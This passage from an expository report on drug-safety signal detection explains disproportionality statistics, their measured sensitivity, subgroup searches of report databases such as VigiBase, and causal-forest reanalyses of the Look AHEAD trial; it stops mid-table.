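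No preset screen covered this harm. European regulators had given manufacturers a list of conditions to watch during the pandemic campaign, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, but narcolepsy was not on it. Timing would also have been a problem, because the median gap between vaccination and the first symptoms was about six weeks, and diagnosis usually takes longer still. A design like the Datalink's compares days 1 to 21 with days 22 to 42, so about half the cases would have begun too late to be counted in either period.

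In 2012, Hanna Nohynek and colleagues reported that vaccinated children and teenagers in Finland had almost thirteen times the rate of the disease found in unvaccinated ones, an extra risk of about 1 in 16,000. Sceptics could reasonably argue that publicity had sent vaccinated children to specialists sooner, but the main analysis ended in mid-August 2010, before the story reached the Finnish press. They could also reasonably argue that the flu virus itself had triggered the disease, since doctors in Beijing saw a rise after the pandemic among mostly unvaccinated patients. Infection may have contributed, but it cannot easily explain so large a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated children in the same country.

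Even "children" was too broad a description of the group at risk. All 34 Finnish patients whom Partinen and colleagues genetically tested carried a variant that only a minority of the population has and that was already associated with narcolepsy. In July 2011, the EMA recommended restricting the vaccine's use in people under 20. The restriction used age, which every clinic knows, rather than the gene variant, which hardly any clinic would have tested for.

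### The harms nobody found

These histories cannot be used to calculate the share of subgroup harms that reviewers miss, because a harm that everyone missed has no case history. Three successes, or even thirty, are consistent with reviewers finding most subgroup harms or very few.

These cases were also likely easier to detect than most. Doctors remember a healthy 16-year-old boy with an inflamed heart, or a child who keeps falling asleep at school. But if a drug raised the risk of heart attack by 50% in women over 80 with poor kidney function, each patient would look like many others on the ward, and no specialist would have reason to call a colleague.

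The histories also don't prove that alert clinicians are better than algorithms. They leave out the harms that clinicians missed and the clusters that worried a doctor but turned out to be chance. The Datalink's false alarms had a stated limit, and its failure to flag myocarditis is known in detail only because its investigators published the method and the result. A fair comparison would count what each method flags in a reference set that includes many pairs of treatments and outcomes with no link.

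## Signal-detection algorithms tested against known side effects

The counting statistics used to screen databases of spontaneous reports are old and simple, and researchers have tested them against reference sets many times. In the EU's database, the standard rule finds about two in five known reactions, and roughly eight of every nine flags are false. It tends to miss harms with few reports because of how the formulas work.

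### Four formulas and their thresholds

Every disproportionality statistic starts from the same four counts of reports.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the drug's reports that name the event by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

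A common rule flags a pair if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, and there are at least three reports. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance threshold.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which makes little difference when the event is uncommon:

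ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

The ROR's 95% confidence limits are exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]. When a is small, 1/a is far larger than the other three terms, so a, the number of reports on this pair, determines nearly all of the uncertainty. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* gives the EMA's rule as a lower confidence limit of at least 1, with at least three reports.

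The information component (IC) is the statistic of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the World Health Organization. It compares a with E, the number of reports expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. E is the drug's total multiplied by the event's total, divided by all reports in the database. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, sets out the current form:

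IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)]

IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 × (a + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (a + 0.5)^(−3/2)

An IC of 1 means about twice as many reports as expected. The usual rule flags a pair if the lower limit, IC₀₂₅, is above 0.

The information component (IC) adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers of reports. This produces shrinkage, which pulls the ratio of observed to expected towards 1, or "nothing unusual", when reports are few. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a single report where the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but the shrunken ratio is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2.9. With 100 reports against 1 expected, the raw ratio is also 100, but the formula reduces it only to 67.

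The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks the ratio, but it takes the amount of shrinkage from the database. The software assumes that the true ratios of all drug-event pairs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. One typically describes the many pairs with a ratio near 1, the other the few with a real excess. After fitting both to the whole database, the software calculates for each pair:

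EBGM = exp{Q × [ψ(α₁ + a) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q) × [ψ(α₂ + a) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

Here α and β are the fitted parameters of each distribution, Q is the probability that the pair belongs to distribution 1, given its count, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) applies a common threshold, which requires the lower 5% limit of the estimate, called EB05 or EBGM05, to exceed 2.

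### Twelve reports and three reports

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on a drug, of which 12 name an event, and a million reports on other drugs, of which 5,000 name it. The shares are 1.2% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 2.4. If the drug had only 250 reports, of which 3 named the event, the share would still be 1.2% and the PRR would still be 2.4. Because this database is hypothetical, the EBGM row below uses the simple prior from Tan and colleagues' example. With a real database, the prior would be estimated from its own reports.

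| Statistic | Usual threshold | 12 of 1,000 reports | 3 of 250 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | Ratio at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 | 2.4 and 8.5: signal | 2.4 and 1.3: no signal |
| ROR | Lower limit above 1 | 1.37: signal | 0.77: no signal |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 0.20: signal | −1.07: no signal |
| EBGM | Lower limit above 2 | 1.33: no signal | 0.62: no signal |

The drug-event pair with three reports fails every test, although the drug may be just as dangerous as one with more reports. The count may be low because few people take the drug, or because an analyst has divided a common drug's reports by age.

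A small count can still produce a signal if the ratio is high enough. With three reports, the ROR has to be a little above 3, while the IC requires the report count to be about nine times the expected number. With one or two reports, the IC formula cannot produce a signal, however small the expected number. None of these four rules would flag the hypothetical liver drug, which caused about 2 reports in its subgroup, ten times the expected 0.2.

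Without this caution, most flags would be single coincidences, because a large database contains millions of possible pairs. Some analysts use even stricter rules. The bone study labels a signal "high-confidence" only if all four statistics flag it, so even the pair with 12 reports would not qualify. Agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are all calculated from the same four counts.

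Reports on other drugs can also hide a signal, an effect called masking. Suppose the million comparison reports grow by 50,000 on a drug well known for causing the event, and 10,000 of the added reports name the event. The share of comparison reports that name the event rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, so the PRR of the drug with 12 reports falls from 2.4 to 0.84.

A high ratio can also be misleading. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an early signal linking statins to the nerve disease ALS. An FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk. The paper also cites a signal of kidney injury with the SGLT2 diabetes drugs, which disappeared when analysts compared these drugs with other active treatments instead of everything in the database.

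### Scores on spontaneous reports

One large comparison covered 220 products and seven databases, four run by companies, one by a national agency and two by international bodies. The researchers built 15 algorithms from five disproportionality statistics, ran them month by month and checked each flag against a reference set of known reactions. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), a presentation for the EMA, shows that on average no algorithm exceeded 50% sensitivity or 30% precision, and none had both the highest sensitivity and the highest precision. Changing the thresholds made more difference than changing the statistic, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) with a suitable threshold could give roughly the same results as any other method. Candore therefore recommends choosing the statistic that is easiest to run and explain.

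More elaborate statistical methods have not clearly improved detection. Tan and colleagues review several newer methods that use the database to estimate the whole shape of the distribution of true ratios. In simulations, these methods estimated the strength of an association better than older Bayesian methods did, but their sensitivity and false discovery rates were only comparable. Better estimates still help reviewers judge the flags. A ratio of 1.5 with a plausible range of 1.45 to 1.65 deserves more confidence than one with a range of 1.05 to 4.95, and a yes-or-no flag doesn't show that difference.

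Candore also gives results for EudraVigilance alone.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ROR lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| ROR lower limit above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Event on the list of designated medical events | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Important event with a fatal outcome | 40.9% | 5.4% |

Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five removes about 40% of the false alarms but also loses about an eighth of the known reactions that the rule had found. That trade-off is good on average, and the EMA accepted it for most medicines, but kept the minimum of three for those under additional monitoring, many of which are new. The lost reactions are those with only three or four reports, so a rule that improves the average score can make the system worse at finding rare harms.

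The list of designated medical events partly makes up for this. These are serious conditions that medicines often cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends that assessors look at them whatever the statistics show, so one or two reports of such an event can reach a human reader. Among drug-event pairs that involved a listed event but had not met the statistical threshold, about 14% were still known reactions, close to the precision the ROR achieved with five reports. The list does not help detect harms that resemble ordinary illnesses, such as a heart attack in an elderly patient, or harms that nobody thought to include, such as the cetirizine itch.

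Candore reports that the combined approach highlighted 74,707 pairs, 44% fewer than the previous method's 134,396, while validated signals rose from 3 to 7. The reduction in work is convincing, but the rise in validated signals is based on very few cases.

These percentages do not transfer easily to another database or year. According to the EMA guideline, they depend on the reference set and the mix of products in the database, and precision tends to fall the longer a product has been on the market. The guideline treats them as relative measures for comparing methods on the same data at the same time.

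### How much earlier the statistics flag a harm

Detecting a known side effect is useful only if the algorithm would have flagged it before regulators identified it. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested this on 191 substances. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the product information of these medicines, including 405 classed as medically important. The investigators applied the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to the stored reports to find when each reaction would first have met the threshold.

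| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised the issue | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

For the 217 reactions flagged earlier, the average lead was 2.45 years. That is a long time for a serious harm, but the average leaves out the 188 reactions that the statistic flagged late or not at all. The investigators found a clear explanation for all but 77 of these failures. The early flags required 1,561 assessments, or 7.2 for each reaction flagged early, which seems manageable for an agency. The investigators concluded that the statistics should supplement the established methods rather than replace them.

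Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues ran a similar test in *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods* (2012), using the French database from January 1996 to July 2002. Their reference set was 243 investigations that the national committee had opened. They compared five methods month by month. The best was a version of the gamma-Poisson model behind the EBGM, set so that an estimated 5% of its flags would be false. It detected 87% of the signals with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the committee opened its investigation.

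The 87% excludes every signal with three or fewer reports, where the formulas are weakest. The French result measures how well the software anticipated the committee's concerns, some of which may have been unfounded, since an investigation does not confirm a reaction.

Both tests count the lead from the day the threshold was met. To gain that much time in practice, someone would have had to read the reports that day, among several false alarms, and believe them. The reports might have contained too little evidence by then to persuade anyone, which would make the real gain smaller than 2.45 years or 15.8 months.

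### Looking at more than the counts

A human assessor who opens a flagged pair wants to know whether the reports are detailed, recent and from different places. vigiRank, a model that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre adopted in 2014, includes such features in the ranking. As Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, explain, it uses five:

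- how many reports are nearly complete
- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written narrative
- how many countries show more reports than expected
- whether there is a disproportionate number of reports, in the whole database or in part of it

The model transforms each feature, multiplies it by a weight learned from past data and adds the results to a constant. It then converts the total x to a score, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). In the developers' fictional example, a drug-event pair has eight reports, including three that are nearly complete and three that are recent. Its total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. The highest possible score is 0.34. A pair whose only supporting feature is a disproportionate report count scores 0.023.

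Most tests of detection algorithms are retrospective, but Caster and colleagues evaluated vigiRank prospectively in the centre's own screening. In May 2014, they used it to rank pairs of a new drug and a serious reaction that had at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. Staff started at the top and assessed 194 pairs, of which 6 (3.1%) eventually became signals. When the centre screened similar pairs with the IC between 2009 and 2013, 1,592 assessments produced 19 signals (1.2%).

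The difference was statistically significant, but if there had been two fewer signals, it could easily have been due to chance. The comparison was also with an earlier period, and the staff and their routine had changed since then. Caster and colleagues argue that these changes would mainly have affected which pairs went forward to the clinical experts, not how the experts judged them. The experts accepted 6 of the 18 pairs they received from vigiRank and 19 of the 215 from the earlier period, which supports the claim that vigiRank gave them better pairs to review.

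The study measured precision, so the number of real harms further down the list is unknown. The assessors stopped at a score of 0.061 and would never have reached a pair whose score came only from a disproportionate number of reports. Some real subgroup harms would also rank low. The link between carbamazepine and HLA-B\*1502 was found in a population in which the variant is common, so early reports might have clustered in a few places and scored low on geographic spread. When Swedish regulators announced their narcolepsy investigation in August 2010, VigiBase held three reports of the condition after Pandemrix, all from Sweden. The two-country minimum in the vigiRank evaluation would have excluded them.

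### The same statistics on health records

Health records also show who took a drug without problems, so they should support better detection than spontaneous reports. DuMouchel, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Disproportionality Safety Signaling Applied to Healthcare Databases*, tested whether disproportionality statistics could take advantage of these records. Their reference set contained 165 true and 234 false drug-outcome pairs for four outcomes: acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack and upper digestive tract bleeding. They ran 48 versions of the analysis for each outcome in each of five real databases.

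Most versions had an AUC (also called AUROC) between 0.35 and 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A few reached about 0.7 for kidney failure in one database. The formulas probably performed poorly because they don't use information on patients who had no event, which is the main advantage of health records.

Methods designed for such records have done better. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, by Coste, Wong and colleagues, reviewed 101 studies published up to July 2021. In the seven that compared several methods on a large range of pairs, average AUCs ran from 0.47 to 0.81. Self-controlled designs, which compare each patient's periods on and off the drug, generally scored higher than other methods and produced the 0.81.

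Machine-learning models scored higher still in separate studies. One, which learned to weigh evidence by Bradford Hill's considerations for judging causation, reached 0.86. For signals in laboratory results, machine-learning models reached 0.80 to 0.82, while disproportionality statistics scored 0.52 to 0.56. The laboratory comparison is more informative because it used the same task for both kinds of method. The 0.86 came from a study with its own test set, and a different choice of pairs could have raised or lowered it.

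Fifteen of the 25 studies that assessed performance drew on datasets from just three projects, so their results are only partly independent. Only ten of the 101 studies gave results separately by drug and outcome. An AUC of 0.8 across all drug-outcome pairs could therefore hide that a method detects kidney injury very well but almost never detects heart attacks. For most methods, nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

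### Why known reactions make a poor test

*Zoo or Savannah?* (Norén, Caster and colleagues, 2014) argues that much of this testing has used the wrong test cases. A detection system is meant to find unknown harms, but most reference sets consist of reactions that have been on the label for years. By then, doctors expect the reaction, look for it and report it. Reports of narcolepsy after Pandemrix in VigiBase, for example, had grown from three to 752 by June 2014, and almost any method would find the link among that many.

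To see whether this changes the ranking of methods, they used two reference sets to compare the IC's lower limit with the crudest alternative, the raw number of reports.

| Reference set | True pairs | False pairs | AUC, IC lower limit | AUC, raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions on European labels, with reports up to May 2013 | 16,811 | 16,811 | 0.622 | 0.739 |
| Historical EMA signals, with reports up to the end of 2004 | 264 | 5,280 | 0.736 | 0.707 |

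Counting reports worked much better than the IC on the established reactions, but the IC did better on signals that were still emerging. The reversal is statistically significant, though the IC's lead of 0.03 is modest, and the two sets differ in more than how well known the reactions were. All four investigators worked at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has used the IC for decades, so they had some reason to prefer the second result. Even so, a test in which raw counts clearly outperform the IC is hard to defend as a way to choose between sophisticated methods.

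Health records have a similar problem. Doctors know that the painkiller naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, so they tend not to prescribe it to patients who have recently bled. British records show unusually few bleeds in the months before a first prescription. A self-controlled method that compares the periods before and after that prescription will find a steep rise, partly because of the doctors' caution. A drug that nobody suspects would show no such dip beforehand. Digestive bleeding is one of the four outcomes in the set of 165 true and 234 false pairs, so this effect may partly explain the good scores of self-controlled designs in the review by Coste and colleagues.

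The pairs marked false are also doubtful, because most sets treat a pair as false if no label or publication supports it. That rule is reasonable for most pairs but wrong for harms not yet discovered, which detection systems are meant to find. A program that had flagged itching after cetirizine in 2010 would have been penalized for a false alarm. Such penalties are probably most common for harms confined to a few patients, since these take longest to reach a label.

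Norén and colleagues propose testing on historical signals, using only the reports that existed before anyone investigated them. They accept that this works for algorithms but not for experienced safety scientists, who remember what the investigations found. A language model trained on the later literature has the same advantage.

### A reference set with dates

Testers need to know when each reaction was officially recognised so that they can cut off the reports at the right point. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, collected those dates for medicines that the EU authorises centrally. They downloaded 17,763 versions of the official product information for 1,513 medicines, dating from 1995 to December 2025. They used DeepSeek V3, a language model, to extract the reactions from the section on undesirable effects in each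 version. They took the date of the first version to include a reaction as the date it was recognised.

A program then matched each listed reaction to a MedDRA term. Exact matching worked for 73.5% of terms. For the rest, the language model proposed up to three likely organ systems and then picked the closest term within them, which resolved another 22.2%. Two researchers checked the model's list for the latest version of every label against the original text and found it 95.1% accurate. The most common error was missing reactions, which they added by hand.

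The set for medicines still on the market contains 110,823 pairs. Of these, 82,534 were on the label from the start and 28,289, about a quarter, were added later. The later additions are the ones that matter for testing signal detection, and there are over a hundred times as many of them as there are pairs in the set of 264 historical signals. They are not all independent, because the labels of generic and brand-name versions of a substance can list the same reactions.

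SIDER, an older set, lists about 140,000 pairs from drug labels, but its makers last updated it in 2015 and it has no dates.

The dates record when the EU finished changing the label, which can be months after somebody noticed the problem, so a careful tester would cut off the reports earlier. The manual check covered only the latest version of each label. If the model overlooked a reaction in an older version, the recorded date would be too late, and a test would include reports made after the reaction was discovered. The set also leaves out withdrawn products and the many medicines authorised by national agencies, which generally include older drugs such as cetirizine. It contains only true pairs, so testers must decide which pairs to call false.

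Kefala and colleagues built the set but did not score any detection method on it. Such a test would show how early a method finds reactions, but not whether it identifies the patients at risk, because none of the set's 36 variables records which patients those are. A method would receive full credit for linking an mRNA vaccine to myocarditis even if it did not show that the risk was concentrated in young men.

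Reference sets for particular groups of patients are much smaller. For the best-known paediatric set, specialists reviewed 256 drug-event pairs. They could classify 37 as true and 90 as false, and only 17 of the true pairs had supporting evidence from children.

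## Searches that examine patient groups separately

Suppose a database holds 14 reports of an event in patients taking a drug, when 10 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Seven of the reports concern patients aged 75 or over, when only 0.5 would be expected in that group. The table shows the information component (IC), the shrunken measure used to screen VigiBase, for these invented numbers.

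| Calculation | Reports | Expected | IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.4 (95%) |
| All patients, adjusted for age | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.4 (95%) |
| Under 75 | 7 | 9.5 | −0.4 | −1.7 (95%) |
| 75 or over | 7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 (99.9%) |

The calculation for all patients raises no signal. Adjusting for age doesn't raise one either, because it still produces a single ratio for everybody. A subgroup analysis calculates a separate ratio for older patients, and its lower limit stays above zero even with a 99.9% interval, which is much stricter than the usual 95%.

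### Splitting compared with adjusting

Subgroup analysis has shown the same advantage in real databases. *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection* (Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier test of how well unadjusted, stratified and subgroup analyses detected established reactions in five databases of spontaneous reports: two from companies, one national and two international. Subgroup analysis performed better than stratified analysis in all five. In the two international databases, it also had higher sensitivity and precision than the unadjusted analysis. In the smaller databases, gains in precision tended to come with some loss of sensitivity, probably because splitting a modest number of reports leaves many groups with too few to raise a signal. Splitting by age, country or region helped most, and splitting by sex helped only a little.

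*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) gives similar results for reports that the FDA released between January 2015 and September 2017. Splitting the reports by age raised the number of signals from 58 to 78, and splitting by sex raised it to 67. Both splits improved sensitivity and precision. Splitting by seriousness reduced the number to 50, so splitting does not always produce more signals.

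In the same study, splitting by age improved the method, but it still performed very poorly on this test. The best c-statistic, another name for the AUC, was 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

### Children

In *Drug Safety Monitoring in Children*, Osokogu, Dodd and colleagues (2016) used the small paediatric reference set to test the PRR and the EBGM on 115,674 FDA reports about patients under 18. At the usual thresholds, the PRR found 37.9% of the true pairs and the EBGM found 17.2%. The table gives the AUC of both measures for each age group, along with the AUC of a crude alternative, the raw number of reports.

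| Age | Reports | PRR | EBGM | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 5,091 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 28 days to 23 months | 12,566 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 to 11 years | 49,982 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 12 to 17 years | 48,035 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| All under 18 | 115,674 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Splitting by age uncovered four true pairs that the analysis of all children had missed. One was ibuprofen and thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the blood cells that stop bleeding, which raised a signal only among adolescents. Splitting also showed that the signal for ibuprofen and acute liver injury, already detected among children as a whole, came from adolescents. Adjusting for age slightly lowered the AUC of both statistics, though the drop could have been due to chance.

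The two statistics performed worst in babies, where neither did significantly better than chance. Babies' organs are still maturing, which is a good reason to examine babies separately from teenagers, but they also have the fewest reports. A database that is large enough for a search among children can therefore be too small for a search among newborns.

### A search through 15.4 million reports

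Sandberg and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre examined whether splitting the reports in VigiBase finds risks that nobody has recognised, which a test against known reactions can't show. They divided 15.4 million reports received up to August 2017 by age, sex, body mass index, pregnancy, underlying condition, country and region. Within each group, they calculated the expected number of reports in the usual way, but from that group's reports alone.

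A combination of drug, event and group became a candidate only if the event stood out in the group but not in the whole database. This meant that the 99.9% interval of the IC lay above zero for the group, while the 95% interval for all patients did not. Alternatively, the investigators accepted a 99% interval above zero in two groups of the same kind, such as two age bands.

The stricter interval limits false alarms from testing so many groups. It also makes small groups harder to flag, because a single group needs at least five reports instead of three to produce a signal, however low the expected number is.

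The event also had to be much more prominent in the group than among other patients. To measure this contrast, the investigators calculated:

IC_Δ = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E × R + 0.5)]

Here O and E are the group's observed and expected reports, and R is the ratio of observed to expected reports among everyone else. IC_Δ had to exceed 1, which corresponds to a ratio at least twice as high in the group as among everyone else. In the invented example, R is 7 ÷ 9.5, or 0.74, and IC_Δ is about 3.1. The patients aged 75 or over meet both requirements.

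The investigators then removed candidates with no reports since 2012 and those with vague drug names such as "vaccines", because nobody could usefully assess them. They also removed a candidate if the group in question accounted for at least 80% of the reports for either the drug or the event, since that left too few other patients for a comparison. They ranked the rest with vigiRank. No candidates for North America or Oceania reached the assessors, because those regions contain too few countries to score well.

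Teams of doctors, pharmacists and data scientists assessed the 354 highest-ranked candidates. They selected 19 for detailed study, and experienced assessors judged seven of those strong enough to communicate to national agencies and the public.

| Group | Drug | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | Ceftriaxone, an antibiotic | Hepatitis |
| Aged 75 or over | Levofloxacin, an antibiotic | Myoclonus (sudden muscle jerks) |
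| Women | Omalizumab, an asthma drug | Anaphylactic shock |
| Men | Aflibercept, which blocks a blood vessel growth factor | Blood clots in the legs and lungs |
| Obese adults | Esomeprazole, which reduces stomach acid | Breast growth in men |
| Underweight adults | Selegiline, a Parkinson's drug | Low blood sugar |
| People in Asia | Glibenclamide, a diabetes drug | Palpitations |

Six of the seven signals are reactions that doctors already knew about, so the new information is who may be at higher risk. The seventh is myoclonus with levofloxacin, which was not yet an established reaction. Seven signals from 354 assessments is a yield of 2%, about the same as the centre's ordinary screening, but the yield varied a great deal by group. Two of the 12 candidates for patients aged 75 or over became signals, compared with none of the 92 for pregnancy and underlying conditions.

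Most of the rejected candidates had a more ordinary explanation. Leuprorelin, for example, treats prostate cancer in men and endometriosis in women, so different events in the two sexes may come from the diseases. In one country, doctors had been monitoring a drug unusually closely. In other cases, patients in the group were more likely to take a second drug that was known to cause the event. Finding these explanations requires medical knowledge and reading the case reports, as well as the counts.

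The seven signals are hypotheses, and some may be wrong. The assessors gave weight to plausible mechanisms, but these are not hard to find. For aflibercept, the assessor suggested that men have less of the growth factor that the drug blocks, so the same dose might leave them with less active growth factor. Yet an analysis during the drug's development had found no clinically relevant effect of sex on the amount of free drug in the blood. The study also can't show how many real risk groups the search missed.

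The search considered only reactions that did not already stand out in the whole database, so it missed any that stood out overall, even if they were much more common in one group. Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines would be excluded once the overall count had risen, as it did in Israel's national figures. Sandberg and colleagues accept that this requirement may need to change.

### What the reports leave out

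A report can be assigned to an age group only if it includes the patient's age. Osokogu and colleagues started with 4.29 million FDA reports and had to discard 1.42 million, about a third, because the age was missing. If children were as common in those reports as in the rest, about 58,000 of the discarded reports were about children, roughly half the number of children's reports that the investigators could use.

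If a third of the reports don't give the patient's age, a search by age group can miss a signal. In the invented example, the 7 reports from patients aged 75 or over would fall to about 5 and the expected number to 0.33. The event would still seem far more common than expected, but the lower 99.9% limit would drop just below zero, and the search would no longer flag it. The reports without an age would still count towards the result for all patients, which shows nothing unusual.

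Recent studies have the same difficulty. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse events associated with tirzepatide*, examined 47,294 FDA reports on a drug for diabetes and weight loss. About a third lacked a usable age. Only 1,266 (less than 3%) gave the patient's weight, even though weight is one of the main reasons for taking the drug, so the investigators left it out of their group comparisons. *Fifteen-year real-world pharmacovigilance of multiple sclerosis disease-modifying therapies* follows the usual practice of excluding a report from a comparison when the relevant detail is missing. This is simple and transparent, but it can bias the result if some kinds of patient are more likely to have incomplete reports.

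Searching by ancestry is even harder. The multiple sclerosis study lists sex, age and weight as the demographic details available in the FDA data. Sandberg and colleagues used country and region mainly as a substitute for ethnicity, so a patient of Taiwanese descent in California would count as North American. VigiBase has no field for pregnancy, so the investigators wrote a program to infer it from the rest of the report. They set the program to avoid false matches, and it missed some real pregnancies. The reports it missed went into the comparison group, which made any difference between pregnant patients and others look smaller.

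Even complete reports can mislead because groups differ in what they report. Among the tirzepatide reports, the odds of injection-site itching being mentioned were 2.4 times as high for women as for men. But when Yu and colleagues compared tirzepatide with other drugs separately for each sex, the reporting odds ratio was about 12.5 for both. Women apparently report this kind of itching more often with other drugs too. For diarrhoea, the same comparison found a signal among men (a ratio of 3.3) but none among women.

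Splitting by dose can be equally confusing. The signal for nausea was strongest at 2.5 mg, the lowest dose. Patients start on that dose, and those who stay on the drug long enough to reach a higher dose may have got used to it. A program that compared the doses without accounting for this could make larger doses appear to cause less nausea.

All these searches require someone to choose the groups beforehand. The multiple sclerosis study divides patients at 60 years and 70 kg, partly because of how the available data were distributed. Such groups would dilute a risk that begins at age 80, or one that affects only patients with both low body weight and poor kidney function. Sandberg and colleagues suggest software that merges neighbouring age bands or countries when their results agree. That would make the boundaries less arbitrary, but the search would still cover only the characteristics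 chosen for it.

### How a causal forest searches a trial

Randomised trials have much better records than report databases, because investigators measure dozens of characteristics in nearly every patient before treatment. Classical subgroup analysis tests these characteristics one at a time. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* that a significant result may still not give doctors a group they can act on, especially for a continuous characteristic such as age.

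A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches combinations of characteristics without being told which ones matter. It estimates how much the treatment changes the risk for patients with a particular set of characteristics, x:

effect(x) = P(event | treated, x) − P(event | untreated, x)

The software does this by comparing similar patients who received different treatments. Scarpa, Bruzelius and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management*, describe a typical procedure:

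1. The software draws a random half of the patients set aside for training.
2. It tries every possible dividing line on every characteristic, such as blood pressure above or below a certain value, and keeps the line that best separates patients by the effect of treatment.
3. It divides the resulting groups in the same way, producing a tree whose final groups are called leaves.
4. It uses the other half of the training patients to estimate the effect in each leaf, by comparing treated with untreated patients.
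5. It repeats the process with new random draws, here until it has 1,000 trees.

Statisticians call using separate patients in step 4 "honesty". If a leaf stands out only because its treated patients were unlucky, the separate patients will probably not show the same difference. Multiple testing is still a problem, because a forest has thousands of leaves. Scarpa and colleagues therefore kept half of the trial's patients out of the forest altogether and used them to test the suspicious groups.

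### The Look AHEAD trial

The best-known claim that a causal forest found a harmed minority comes from Look AHEAD, a trial that assigned 5,145 overweight or obese American adults with type 2 diabetes to either an intensive diet and exercise programme or occasional education sessions. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for angina. After a median of 9.6 years, the programme had no clear effect on this outcome on average (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.09).

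Healio's *Look AHEAD* (2017) reports a reanalysis in which Aaron Baum and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave a causal forest 84 characteristics measured at the start. The two most important were HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and the patient's own rating of general health. Baum's team built the forest using half of the available patients and tested the resulting groups on the other half.

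| Patients in the test half | Events with the programme | Events in the control group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c below 6.8% and a health rating below 48 | 27 of 171 (15.8%) | 15 of 179 (8.4%) | +7.4 (0.6 to 14.2) |
| Everybody else | 167 of 1,046 (16.0%) | 205 of 1,055 (19.4%) | −3.5 (−6.7 to −0.2) |

If these results are right, the programme helped six in seven patients and harmed the rest, but the neutral average hid this. Testing on a separate half of the data makes the finding more credible than an ordinary subgroup result. But both intervals come close to zero, and the harmed group had only 42 events. Among patients in the programme, the two groups had almost the same risk. The apparent harm comes from the control patients in the smaller group, who had surprisingly few events for people who rated their health as poor.

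Healio also notes that the harmed group reported less exercise than the other participants. That might explain why the programme did not help them, but it hardly explains why their risk would nearly double.

Other researchers have since analysed the same trial in different ways:

- *Heterogeneity of treatment effects from an intensive lifestyle weight loss intervention* (2019) used a regression model with every possible interaction between the programme and the patients' characteristics. In the quarter of patients with the best predicted effect, the hazard ratio was 0.64. In the quarter with the worst, it was 1.37.
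- Bancks, Pilla and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events*, divided the participants into fifths by HbA1c alone.
- Davis, Huckfeldt and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of an Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, a 2024 conference abstract, also used causal forests.
- Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, used a Bayesian version of the causal forest and then summarised its results in a simple decision tree.

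The analyses that name particular groups disagree about who was harmed.

| Analysis | Apparently harmed | Apparently helped |
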